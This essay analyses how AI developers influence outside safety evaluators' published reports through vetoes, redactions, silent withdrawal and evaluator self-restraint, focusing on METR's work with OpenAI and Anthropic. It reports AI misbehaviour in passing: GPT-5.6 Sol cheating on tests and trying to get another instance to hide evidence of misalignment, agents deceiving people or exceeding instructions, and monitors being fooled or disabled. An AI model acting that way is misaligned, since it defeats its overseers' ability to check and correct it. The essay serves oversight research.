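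OpenAI also left the criticism in place. METR still told readers that OpenAI had published neither clear criteria for High capability nor a justification for them. When METR raised the problem again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, meaning thresholds set in advance. METR reported that OpenAI had not shared the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. OpenAI was probably not trying to suppress the criticism, since it approved all of this and the footnote about the edit.

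The argument against the removal is that comparing the text before and after was the most direct way for METR to judge whether OpenAI had followed a recommendation. A rule that keeps drafts confidential will often remove this kind of evidence from a methodology review, because the reviewers are there to get the draft changed. Here the rule removed evidence on the only high-urgency recommendation that METR considered unfinished.

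OpenAI could describe the changes itself, and wrote in the model card that it had clarified the criteria and "edited the paper text accordingly". METR's comparison probably concerned that edit, although neither organization has confirmed this. If so, OpenAI told the public that it had improved the passage, but METR could not describe the earlier version, which readers would need to judge that claim.

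How much the deletion weakened the criticism depends on what the draft contained. If the draft included a rule, such as the number of expert baselines a model must beat, and OpenAI replaced it with a reference to holistic judgment, the comparison would have shown OpenAI becoming less specific after METR had asked it to be more specific. If the draft didn't address the subject at all, the comparison would have shown a modest improvement, and the deletion may even have deprived OpenAI of some credit. METR's statement that its conclusions did not change is compatible with either possibility.

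The ordinary explanation of OpenAI's motive is better supported, because OpenAI gave a general reason for the deletion and let METR publish both the criticism and the fact of the deletion. But the deletion still removed evidence that readers could have used to judge the criticism. A developer can stay within the limits of a confidentiality check and still weaken the case against it, especially if it treats whole categories of material as confidential without asking whether a particular passage would do any harm. A description of how OpenAI decides that a model is dangerous seems much less sensitive than a description of the data it used to make one dangerous, unless the draft revealed the internal thresholds.

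### What readers could still check

Wallace and colleagues wrote in the published paper that they did not aim to make a final determination of risk, which they described as a holistic process involving test results, threat models, safeguards "and more". METR acknowledged that this was consistent with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which treats test results as indications and leaves room for overall judgment. However, OpenAI's answer did not give METR the clear criteria it had asked for.

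The public documents also show why METR wanted them. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat its 80th-percentile expert baseline of 63%, but none beat the "consensus expert" baseline of 80%. Whether a model beats the experts on this test therefore depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. METR's count of three tests on which o3 had beaten the experts seems to use the lower one.

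In the model card, OpenAI calls 54% on ProtocolQA the consensus expert baseline, while Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The discrepancy may be a slip, and the models scored below 54%. But an outsider cannot work out a threshold from these two documents, and anyone can confirm this without seeing the draft.

OpenAI also recorded a high-urgency recommendation, apparently from a reviewer other than METR, to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test gave a unique safety signal, and added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for the release.

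They still cannot tell whether the paper became more or less specific about the criteria. SecureBio and Kang also saw an early draft, but under OpenAI's rule on drafts they would presumably need permission to describe it.

An evaluator can sometimes tell readers more about a removal without revealing confidential details. Several months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR's review summarized the redactions in the public version. In the gpt-oss footnote, METR identified the subject of the deleted comparison and OpenAI's reason for deleting it, but did not say whether the comparison made OpenAI's response look better or worse.

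## The right to block a report

Blocking a report keeps all of it from readers, including conclusions that would have revealed no secrets. After a redaction, the evaluator can still publish the rest and, if its contract allows, tell readers that something is missing. A contract can grant the developer both powers, so a report with no redactions may still have needed the developer's consent.

METR has described two such cases in enough detail to compare them. OpenAI could have blocked some of the conclusions in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and Anthropic could have blocked an entire review that criticized its risk report, but neither company did.

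### OpenAI's power over the GPT-5.6 Sol report

OpenAI's informal understanding with METR limited the review to confidentiality, but the contract let OpenAI block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The difference matters only if OpenAI objects to a conclusion, as it might if METR found something that could delay a launch. METR could then remind OpenAI of the informal understanding, but only OpenAI would have a right it could enforce. OpenAI's communications team also had to approve the post alongside its lawyers, which is a little odd because checking for trade secrets doesn't require people whose job is the company's reputation. The team may have been coordinating the post's timing with the launch, and METR says the review led to no changes that it considered problematic.

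OpenAI had the same power over earlier reports. METR disclosed the approval requirement in identical words when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. That report was favorable, since METR considered the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. The GPT-5.6 Sol report was a better test of OpenAI's restraint because it contained embarrassing findings.

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Because the model cheated at a record rate, its estimated time horizon could be 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts did not help much, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long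 tasks. METR also described incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

OpenAI approved all of this, but it may have had little legal power to stop METR from publishing the cheating rate. Once the model was public, METR could probably have rerun most of the tests as an ordinary customer. OpenAI had more power to block conclusions that relied on inside information. METR judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR was also reassured about OpenAI's ability to catch severe misalignment, partly because of the incidents OpenAI had disclosed. Both conclusions favored OpenAI, so it had no reason to block them.

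A later model could give OpenAI a reason to block a report. METR wrote that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. An evaluator would need internal evidence to support that concern, and OpenAI could block a conclusion that depended on it. Under these terms, sharing more information helps the evaluator understand the risk but also lets the developer block more of the evaluator's conclusions.

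### Anthropic's veto over a critical review

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). AI that could do researchers' jobs might greatly speed up progress in dangerous fields, including AI itself.

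METR agreed that the risk was very low in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published on May 8, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that the model was substantially automating a dangerous field.

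Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements in tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR found several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have given the same answer.
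- The survey began by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk tier. The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could push people toward low answers.
- Five employees first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

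METR also argued that AI could be dangerous before it fully automated research. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction, progress could still become much faster.

The two organizations had a mutual NDA, which let Anthropic review the text before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information. METR could have told readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it aimed to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

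Anthropic could have weakened this review without using its veto. METR learned the survey's questions and headings, and that one employee had not answered, through private correspondence. Anthropic could have called these details confidential and redacted them, which would have attracted less attention than blocking the review. Instead, it let METR publish them, which is better evidence of restraint than the unused veto.

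Anthropic influenced the text, but readers can see how. METR sent it a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. On April 27, METR submitted two versions of the review, one assessing Anthropic's risk report as it stood and the other assuming that Anthropic would make its planned corrections. In the second version, METR dropped its complaint about the missing answer and a smaller complaint about wording. METR published both and recommends the original. It could not offer a similar comparison for gpt-oss because OpenAI asked it to delete its reference to an earlier draft.

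Anthropic had the same veto over METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging important work was "very low but not negligible". But it thought the model might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and found little evidence that put an upper limit on the model's abilities. During Anthropic's review, METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. None of METR's major conclusions depended on the missing information.

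### What Anthropic's policy promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, two months after METR published the May review. Section 3.6, on external review of risk reports, requires reviewers to protect confidential information, such as a model's size or cost. Anthropic promises to place no other limits on what they publish, which rules out a general veto. Reviewers may also publish concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

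Section 3.6 also calls for reviewers to judge Anthropic's redactions to its own report. METR had already tried this in March on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public sabotage report. It accepted the removals overall, but found that one passage labeled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. A reviewer that needs the company's permission to publish is in a weak position to make such criticisms.

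Anthropic has to complete a full external review only if a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI R&D. One way to cross it is for AI to make AI progress twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much.

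The company therefore decides whether the obligation applies, and in August 2026 the decision seems to have been close. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. If this factor is the doubling in the policy, a slightly higher estimate could have made an external review mandatory.

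Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an external review, but the policy allows that review to be kept private. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested a review for the August report, and recommended that it do so next time.

Section 3.6 applies only to risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. It contains no commitment about what evaluators may publish after testing a model before release, and no procedure for settling disputes over whether a passage is confidential.

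### Whether the veto continued

Anthropic still had a veto over at least one METR review after the new policy took effect. The evidence for the other documents is less complete:

| METR document | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's power over publication | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | March 12 | Redaction and general veto | One minor criticism rephrased |
| Review of automated R&D, February risk report | May 8 | Redaction and general veto | No redactions |
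| Summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation | September 22 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Review of misalignment, August risk report | October 20 | General veto | No redactions |
| Review of automated R&D, August risk report, with a companion assessment | November 5 | Redaction, apparently no veto | Most of the key evidence redacted from the companion assessment |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed the veto in METR's October review of the August report's section on misalignment. The veto is hard to reconcile with the policy Anthropic had adopted three months earlier. Anthropic may have considered the review voluntary, and so outside the full process in section 3.6, or it may not have updated a contract from the pilot. It would not clearly have broken a commitment in either case, but someone who had read only the policy would not have expected a veto.

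It is unclear whether Anthropic could block METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluation as a partnership, which means Anthropic was involved but doesn't show who controlled publication. A veto seems likely, since Anthropic had one over reviews both before and after this summary. But METR may use different terms for pre-deployment summaries. For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic could edit the summary and METR approved the final wording.

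By November 5, the terms had apparently changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described Anthropic's power as a right to redact, and METR could tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This fits Boero's report that METR's embedded team could publish without a company veto. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

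METR published a companion assessment the same day. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized its main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

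Readers could therefore check METR's reasoning more easily in May, when Anthropic had a veto and redacted nothing, than in November, when it apparently had no veto and redacted a great deal. Without the veto, Anthropic could not suppress METR's conclusion, but it could still remove most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic also left in some unflattering details. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private risk report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

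### The argument that an unused veto still matters

No METR report described here was blocked by its developer, so it is tempting to treat the veto as a legal formality. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. An evaluator that knows a developer can block its report has a reason to write one that the developer will accept.
2. The evaluator needs the developer's cooperation in the future, which strengthens this reason.
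3. If the evaluator softens a finding in advance, readers see no trace of the change.
4. Readers see only the reports that developers allowed, so those reports cannot show how often developers block others.

If all four are true, a long series of published reports tells readers little about whether vetoes distort what they learn.

Evaluators surely have an incentive to write a report the developer will accept. METR's statement that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review covers only changes made after OpenAI read the draft, and an evaluator could have been cautious while writing it. But evaluators also have a reason to be frank, because their reports are worthless if nobody believes them. The incentive to please Anthropic does not seem to have had much effect on METR's May review, in which METR told the public that Anthropic had miscounted its main survey and made an inadequate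 case.

METR depends on developers for access but not for income. Its *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If METR lost a developer's goodwill, it could survive but could no longer study that developer's unreleased models. Anthropic's policy recognizes this problem and says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

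However, removing the veto would not end this dependence, because a developer that dislikes a report could still refuse to work with the evaluator again. Part of the argument is therefore about access in general rather than vetoes.

Softening leaves a trace when an evaluator records how the developer persuaded it, but not when an author decides against writing a criticism down. In its March review, METR marked criticisms that it had withdrawn or downgraded after private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, METR first rated as significant the lack of information about an automated scan, which Anthropic had used to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic then supplied more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that a basic human check of these had found nothing more worrying. METR downgraded the issue to minor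 and told readers why.

The final premise, that readers see only the reports developers allowed, is true by definition. How much it matters depends on how often developers block reports and how many reports go unpublished for other reasons.

### A selection example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that outside evaluators test 100 models and 20 of the tests produce adverse findings, ones that would embarrass the developer or suggest serious risk. Developers block half of the adverse reports and none of the others. Of the 90 unblocked reports, 30% remain unpublished for innocent reasons, such as a staff shortage or a technical failure.

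| Outcome | Adverse | Not adverse | Total | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 7 | 56 | 63 | 11% |
| Blocked | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Unpublished for innocent reasons | 3 | 24 | 27 | 11% |
| All unpublished | 13 | 24 | 37 | 35% |
| All tests | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

Even if every published report is honest, a reader who sees only those reports would conclude that about 11% of tests produce adverse findings, when the true figure is 20%.

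A reader who learns that a test took place but no report followed should raise the estimated chance of an adverse finding from 20% to 35%. This is a reason for suspicion, but not a strong one. Developers blocked only 10 of the 37 missing reports, so a company that blocks a report can plausibly offer an innocent explanation for its absence.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *p* be the share of tests with adverse findings, *b* the share of adverse reports that developers block, and *q* the share of the remaining reports that stay unpublished for innocent reasons. Then:

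- Adverse share of published reports = *p*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *pb*)
- Adverse share of unpublished reports = [*pb* + *p*(1 − *b*)*q*] / [*pb* + (1 − *pb*)*q*]

The first formula omits the innocent rate *q* because reports that go missing for unrelated reasons make the published record smaller but don't bias it. Blocking adverse reports does bias it, but if developers blocked only a tenth of them, 18% of published reports would be adverse, close to the true 20%. The bias is serious only if blocking is fairly common, and nobody who isn't party to the contracts knows how common it is.

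The result of the second formula depends heavily on *q*, the share of unblocked reports that go missing. If only 5% of them went missing, the chance that a missing report was adverse would rise from 35% to 72%. If 60% did, it would fall to 25%. A developer that wants readers to trust its restraint in blocking reports should therefore want evaluators to have a firm schedule for publishing. Anthropic asks external reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving a risk report, which gives readers some idea of when to start asking questions. Readers should allow for delays, though, because METR's May review took about two months.

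The example assumes that delays unrelated to blocking are equally likely for good and bad findings. But an evaluator may spend longer checking a worrying result. A missing report would then be a stronger sign of a bad finding, even if the developer had not blocked it.

None of this helps readers who don't know that a test took place, because they can't tell a blocked report from a test that never happened. METR's list of past evaluations doesn't solve the problem, because it includes only public reports. Anthropic's approach in the spring of 2026 was more useful. It allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the risk reports. If Anthropic had then used its veto, people would have known that a review was missing.

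### Critical reports and the cost of blocking

Defenders of these arrangements can fairly point out that developers have let critical reports through and that blocking one would hurt the developer. OpenAI approved a report that said its flagship model cheated unusually often, and Anthropic allowed METR to call its evidence inadequate. A developer that blocked a report might lose the evaluator, and its own employees could object. Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, many of whom would probably notice if an expected outside review did not appear.

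Blocking a report does a developer more harm if people find out. Anthropic had much to lose by blocking one in the spring, because METR could talk about its work. A company would risk less if its evaluators had to keep both the test and the contract terms secret, as OpenAI's published contract excerpts seem to require. A developer also weighs the harm from blocking a report against the harm from publishing it. It has little reason to block moderate criticism, but it might accept a damaging dispute to suppress a finding that could stop a launch. Developers' restraint over moderate criticism is therefore weak evidence of what they would do in the most serious cases.

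In its published reviews from March, May and November 2026, METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the overall risk was low. The March and May reviews had a "critical" rating for problems severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and METR never used it. The simplest explanation is that METR did think the risk was low, and it gave detailed reasons. But Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to let METR publish a review that calls one of its models too dangerous.

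## Influence without an approval right

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on May 19, 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four developers had a contractual right to approve the report, which METR called "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements. That spring, Anthropic could still veto METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. All four companies could also shape what readers learned from the Frontier Risk Report, partly through powers that METR gave them and partly because METR wanted to keep working with them. Nearly all the public information about this comes from METR, which described the limits of the exercise in the report's executive summary and notes.

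### How METR produced the report

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

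The procedure had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.
2. METR analyzed this material, ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
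4. METR wrote the public report, adding evidence from system cards, tests of public models and other published work.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

The companies had the most power at the third step. By then a company could have read METR's private findings about it, but it had not seen the public report. When it saw the public draft, it could only comment. If it disliked how METR had interpreted a fact it had already cleared, it had no right to block that interpretation. METR wrote in its own summary, reposted as backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies "had no editorial control".

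### The silent exit

A company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of any of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. A company could therefore wait for the private report, decide that the findings were too damaging and withdraw. METR acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn "for any reason".

Readers know that the four named companies stayed in the pilot, but not whether a fifth started and left. News of METR's other work doesn't help much, because METR can keep even its relationships with developers confidential. For example, METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments and says xAI has given it access and tokens, but neither company appears in the Frontier Risk Report. There is no reason to think either left the pilot, since METR may have worked with them only on other projects, but the public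 record could look the same if one had.

A company's exit could also distort conclusions about the industry. Suppose five companies join, and METR finds that the monitoring systems at four of them catch most misbehavior by AI agents, while the fifth company's systems miss most of it. The fifth company reads its private report and leaves. METR can then accurately describe the other four, but a reader who takes them as typical of the industry will be too optimistic. METR's staff would know that the fifth company did worse but would be unable to say so.

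The option to leave may also have given companies some bargaining power. A company that wanted a passage removed could threaten to withdraw all its information if METR refused. METR doesn't report any such threat, but it might take the possibility into account even if no company made one.

METR offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relationships with the companies. The option probably made joining easier, because nobody had run an exercise like this before and a company could not predict what METR would find. Readers may have lost little this time, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stayed, but they would lose more in an exercise that one of them quietly left.

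### Redacted and anonymous facts

Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentions no requirement that the information be dangerous to publish or valuable to a competitor, so it seems companies could also redact facts that were merely embarrassing.

Anonymizing a fact keeps it in the report but hides which company it concerns. If METR wrote that one participant had failed to investigate an incident, readers would learn that such failures happen, but they could not hold the company responsible. The other three participants would also come under suspicion.

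METR puts a redaction summary statement at the top of a report. It used this statement to assure readers that companies had redacted nothing important beyond what it noted in the text. If METR considers the missing information important, it can instead publish what it calls a "qualified" statement or explain the gap in the text.

METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it calls "a subjective judgment call". Readers therefore don't know how many other supporting details companies removed, on what subjects or at whose request.

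The statement is most useful to someone who wants to know whether METR's main conclusions hold, and less useful for other questions. For example, if a company redacted the fact that nobody reviewed its monitoring alerts on weekends, METR might reasonably decide that this made no difference to its overall conclusion about rogue deployments and not mention the redaction, even though a regulator responsible for that company would want to know about it.

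In March, METR judged each redaction Anthropic made to its sabotage report, but METR published no similar count for its own report in May.

### Redactions METR did not contest

METR could object when a company asked for a redaction, but it set "a relatively high bar" for objecting. It attributes this to its need for strong working relationships. Some details may be missing because METR decided they were not worth arguing over.

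This influence is harder to detect than the redactions. METR has not said how many requests it disputed or how often a company conceded. Readers of the report cannot distinguish a necessary redaction from one that METR considered unjustified but accepted.

There is a practical case for the high bar. METR was negotiating with four companies under a process that had "no established template", and arguing over a minor detail could have made it harder to win a dispute about an important finding. The drawback is that companies learn which requests METR will accept. METR believes future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public.

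### Claims and comparisons METR left out

Evaluators can leave things out of a report without the developer asking them to. An evaluator exercises self-restraint when, to stay on good terms with the developer, it omits or softens something it would otherwise have published. Ordinary editorial judgment can lead to the same omission, but an editor who cuts a claim because the evidence is weak would do so whichever company the claim embarrassed.

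METR says it sometimes left out unflattering statements because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Both are ordinary editorial reasons. For example, METR would have been right to leave out an employee's unsupported passing remark that colleagues ignored monitoring alerts. But if METR had logs showing that employees ignored the alerts, leaving out the claim would have been self-restraint, because the logs would bear directly on whether a rogue deployment could succeed. By METR's account, it did not omit claims of that kind.

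Two things give reason to doubt that this was only ordinary editing. First, METR discusses these omissions in the same passage where it explains how its relationships with companies affected its judgment calls, so goodwill seems to have played some part. Second, METR publishes uncertain claims when it considers them useful. For example, it published three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol while saying that none was robust. "Solidly defensible" may therefore be a stricter standard than METR usually applies, and METR has not said whether it held flattering claims to the same standard.

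On the other hand, the time horizon was central to the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, whereas the omitted claims were peripheral and poorly supported. The most likely explanation is that most of the omissions were ordinary editing and that concern for relationships decided some close cases. METR has disclosed that it left out claims, but readers can't check this explanation without seeing them. METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen, which it wrote without the companies' involvement, don't offer a useful comparison because METR had no inside information about those companies to leave out.

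METR showed self-restraint more clearly when it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It attributes this to its need for good relationships, not to weak evidence.

It could have given a methodological reason, because the companies did not all undergo the same tests. The three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, for example, was a separate project that an Anthropic employee started. METR reports that its researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but that monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. A ranking that used this result could have made Anthropic look worse than companies that had not allowed such a test.

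Readers can see that METR did not rank the companies, but they cannot work out the ranking themselves. METR's progress report, for instance, describes the companies' monitoring systems as "of variable quality" without saying whose were better. Readers learn that some companies have room to improve, but no particular company comes under pressure to do so.

### Dependence on access and METR's assurance

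METR stands by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". This assurance deserves some weight because METR volunteered most of the facts that a critic would use against it, and its findings were critical. It reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them.

METR also criticized one of the participants, Anthropic, while the exercise was still under way. On May 8, eleven days before the Frontier Risk Report came out, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case on automated research that found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic still gave METR wider access that August, so at least for criticism of this severity, METR could be candid without losing access.

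But METR's assurance applies to the claims it published. A reader could accept all of them and still object to what METR left out. Omissions matter most for the reassuring half of the conclusion, that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. If a company had removed evidence of a serious weakness in its defenses, its agents might have been more dangerous than readers would think. METR says companies removed nothing important beyond what it noted, so readers have to trust its judgment of what was important.

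A reader commenting on METR's post argued that METR needs its relationships with the companies more than they need its evaluations. That is true, although METR's independent funding reduces the imbalance. A company can turn to other evaluators. Anthropic, for example, also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with several more organizations, including Hugging Face. But METR can see Anthropic's unreleased models only through Anthropic. METR also hoped to repeat the exercise in late 2026, so it had reason to care what the companies thought of the first one.

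The omissions METR describes would mostly favor the companies. They probably did little to weaken its broad conclusion about the industry, which was already uncomfortable for all four participants. They are a bigger problem for anyone judging a single company. For example, if METR doesn't criticize Google or Meta on some point, that is weak evidence that it found nothing to criticize.

### Apollo Research's norms

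Apollo Research depends on developers in a different way, because it generally charges them for its work. Its conflict-of-interest policy, published in November 2025, deals mainly with money. It bans outcome-based pay and separate grants or investments, which stops a developer from directly rewarding a favorable report. But a paid evaluator may still hope for another contract, even if its fee for the current one is fixed.

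One of Apollo Research's rules is to turn down work that would misrepresent its research or findings. This could protect it from a developer that wanted to distort a finding. However, the rule is about which work Apollo accepts, and developers usually ask for changes after the work is done. Apollo also does not explain whether leaving some results out of a report counts as misrepresentation.

Apollo restricts publication for its own security reasons. Each new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify it. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from what it publishes. These precautions are sensible for research that could help someone misuse AI, but readers may not be able to tell whether Apollo or its client wanted a passage removed.

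Apollo and METR also state different rules for staff conflicts of interest. Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. METR tries to reduce conflicts and discloses those that remain. It applied this policy during its work at Anthropic in the fall of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. Apollo might have recused this person, depending on whether it counts a job offer as a financial interest.

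Neither policy can do much about an evaluator's need for future access. Apollo's norms do include a commitment to avoid a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, which could start if evaluators competed for developers' business by being lenient.

### What changed in the second exercise

METR's second exercise, from August to October 2026, took place only at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

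| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Right to approve the public report | None | Apparently none |
| Right to redact | Any non-public information about the company | Any non-public information |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR noted those it considered highly relevant | METR described those important to its conclusions and listed evidence it could and could not discuss |
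| Silent exit | Available until a company approved disclosure of its information | Unclear |
| Effect of redactions | Some supporting details removed | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

METR's right to tell readers about redactions is clearer in the second exercise and follows an approach to transparency that METR published on October 14. The new terms did not cover all of METR's work with Anthropic that month. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto because their review began before Anthropic announced the new arrangements, but they expected different terms in future.

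It is unclear whether Anthropic could have left the second exercise silently, because it had announced METR's access on October 15 and people would have noticed if no report appeared. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic did drop one part of the work, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers know that Anthropic called off the check, though not what it would have found. They would learn less about a company that left the first exercise.

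Redaction did more damage to the second report than to the first. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might therefore have reached a different estimate from the same evidence. Cotra argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. She also thinks publishing the evidence makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

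It is hard to say whether the redactions made progress look faster or slower. Anthropic could have reasons to downplay rapid progress, since it may alarm regulators, or to emphasize it, since it may also attract investors.

METR also still depends on companies for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged a risk that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. METR did criticize them, at least mildly, and told readers how much was missing. Readers cannot know whether it would have objected more strongly if it had not needed Anthropic's cooperation again.

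The redactions have also kept the evidence from the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) pointed out that Anthropic could keep the material from competitors and still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by December 11.

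## Findings that reach the public only through the developer or not at all

Many evaluators of unreleased models never publish a full report of their own. Their results either appear in the developer's system card, in the evaluator's or the developer's words, or remain unpublished.

| Form of publication | Who chooses the words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own report | The evaluator, within whatever review the contract allows | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
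| Evaluator's text in the system card | The evaluator drafts the text, and the developer may edit it or pick excerpts | METR on Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Developer's summary in the system card | The developer, sometimes after the evaluator has checked the facts | OpenAI's account of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report |
| No publication | Nobody | Usually unknown to outsiders |

Readers of a system card often can't tell whether a passage about outside testing is the evaluator's text or the developer's summary. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI labeled its account of METR's work "OpenAI's summary" and linked to the full report. It put no such label on its accounts of tests by Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, though it has the final say over all these accounts.

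### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of it for sabotage, strategic deception, scheming and sandbagging. Apollo advised against releasing that version, and the public learned this from Anthropic's system card for the model.

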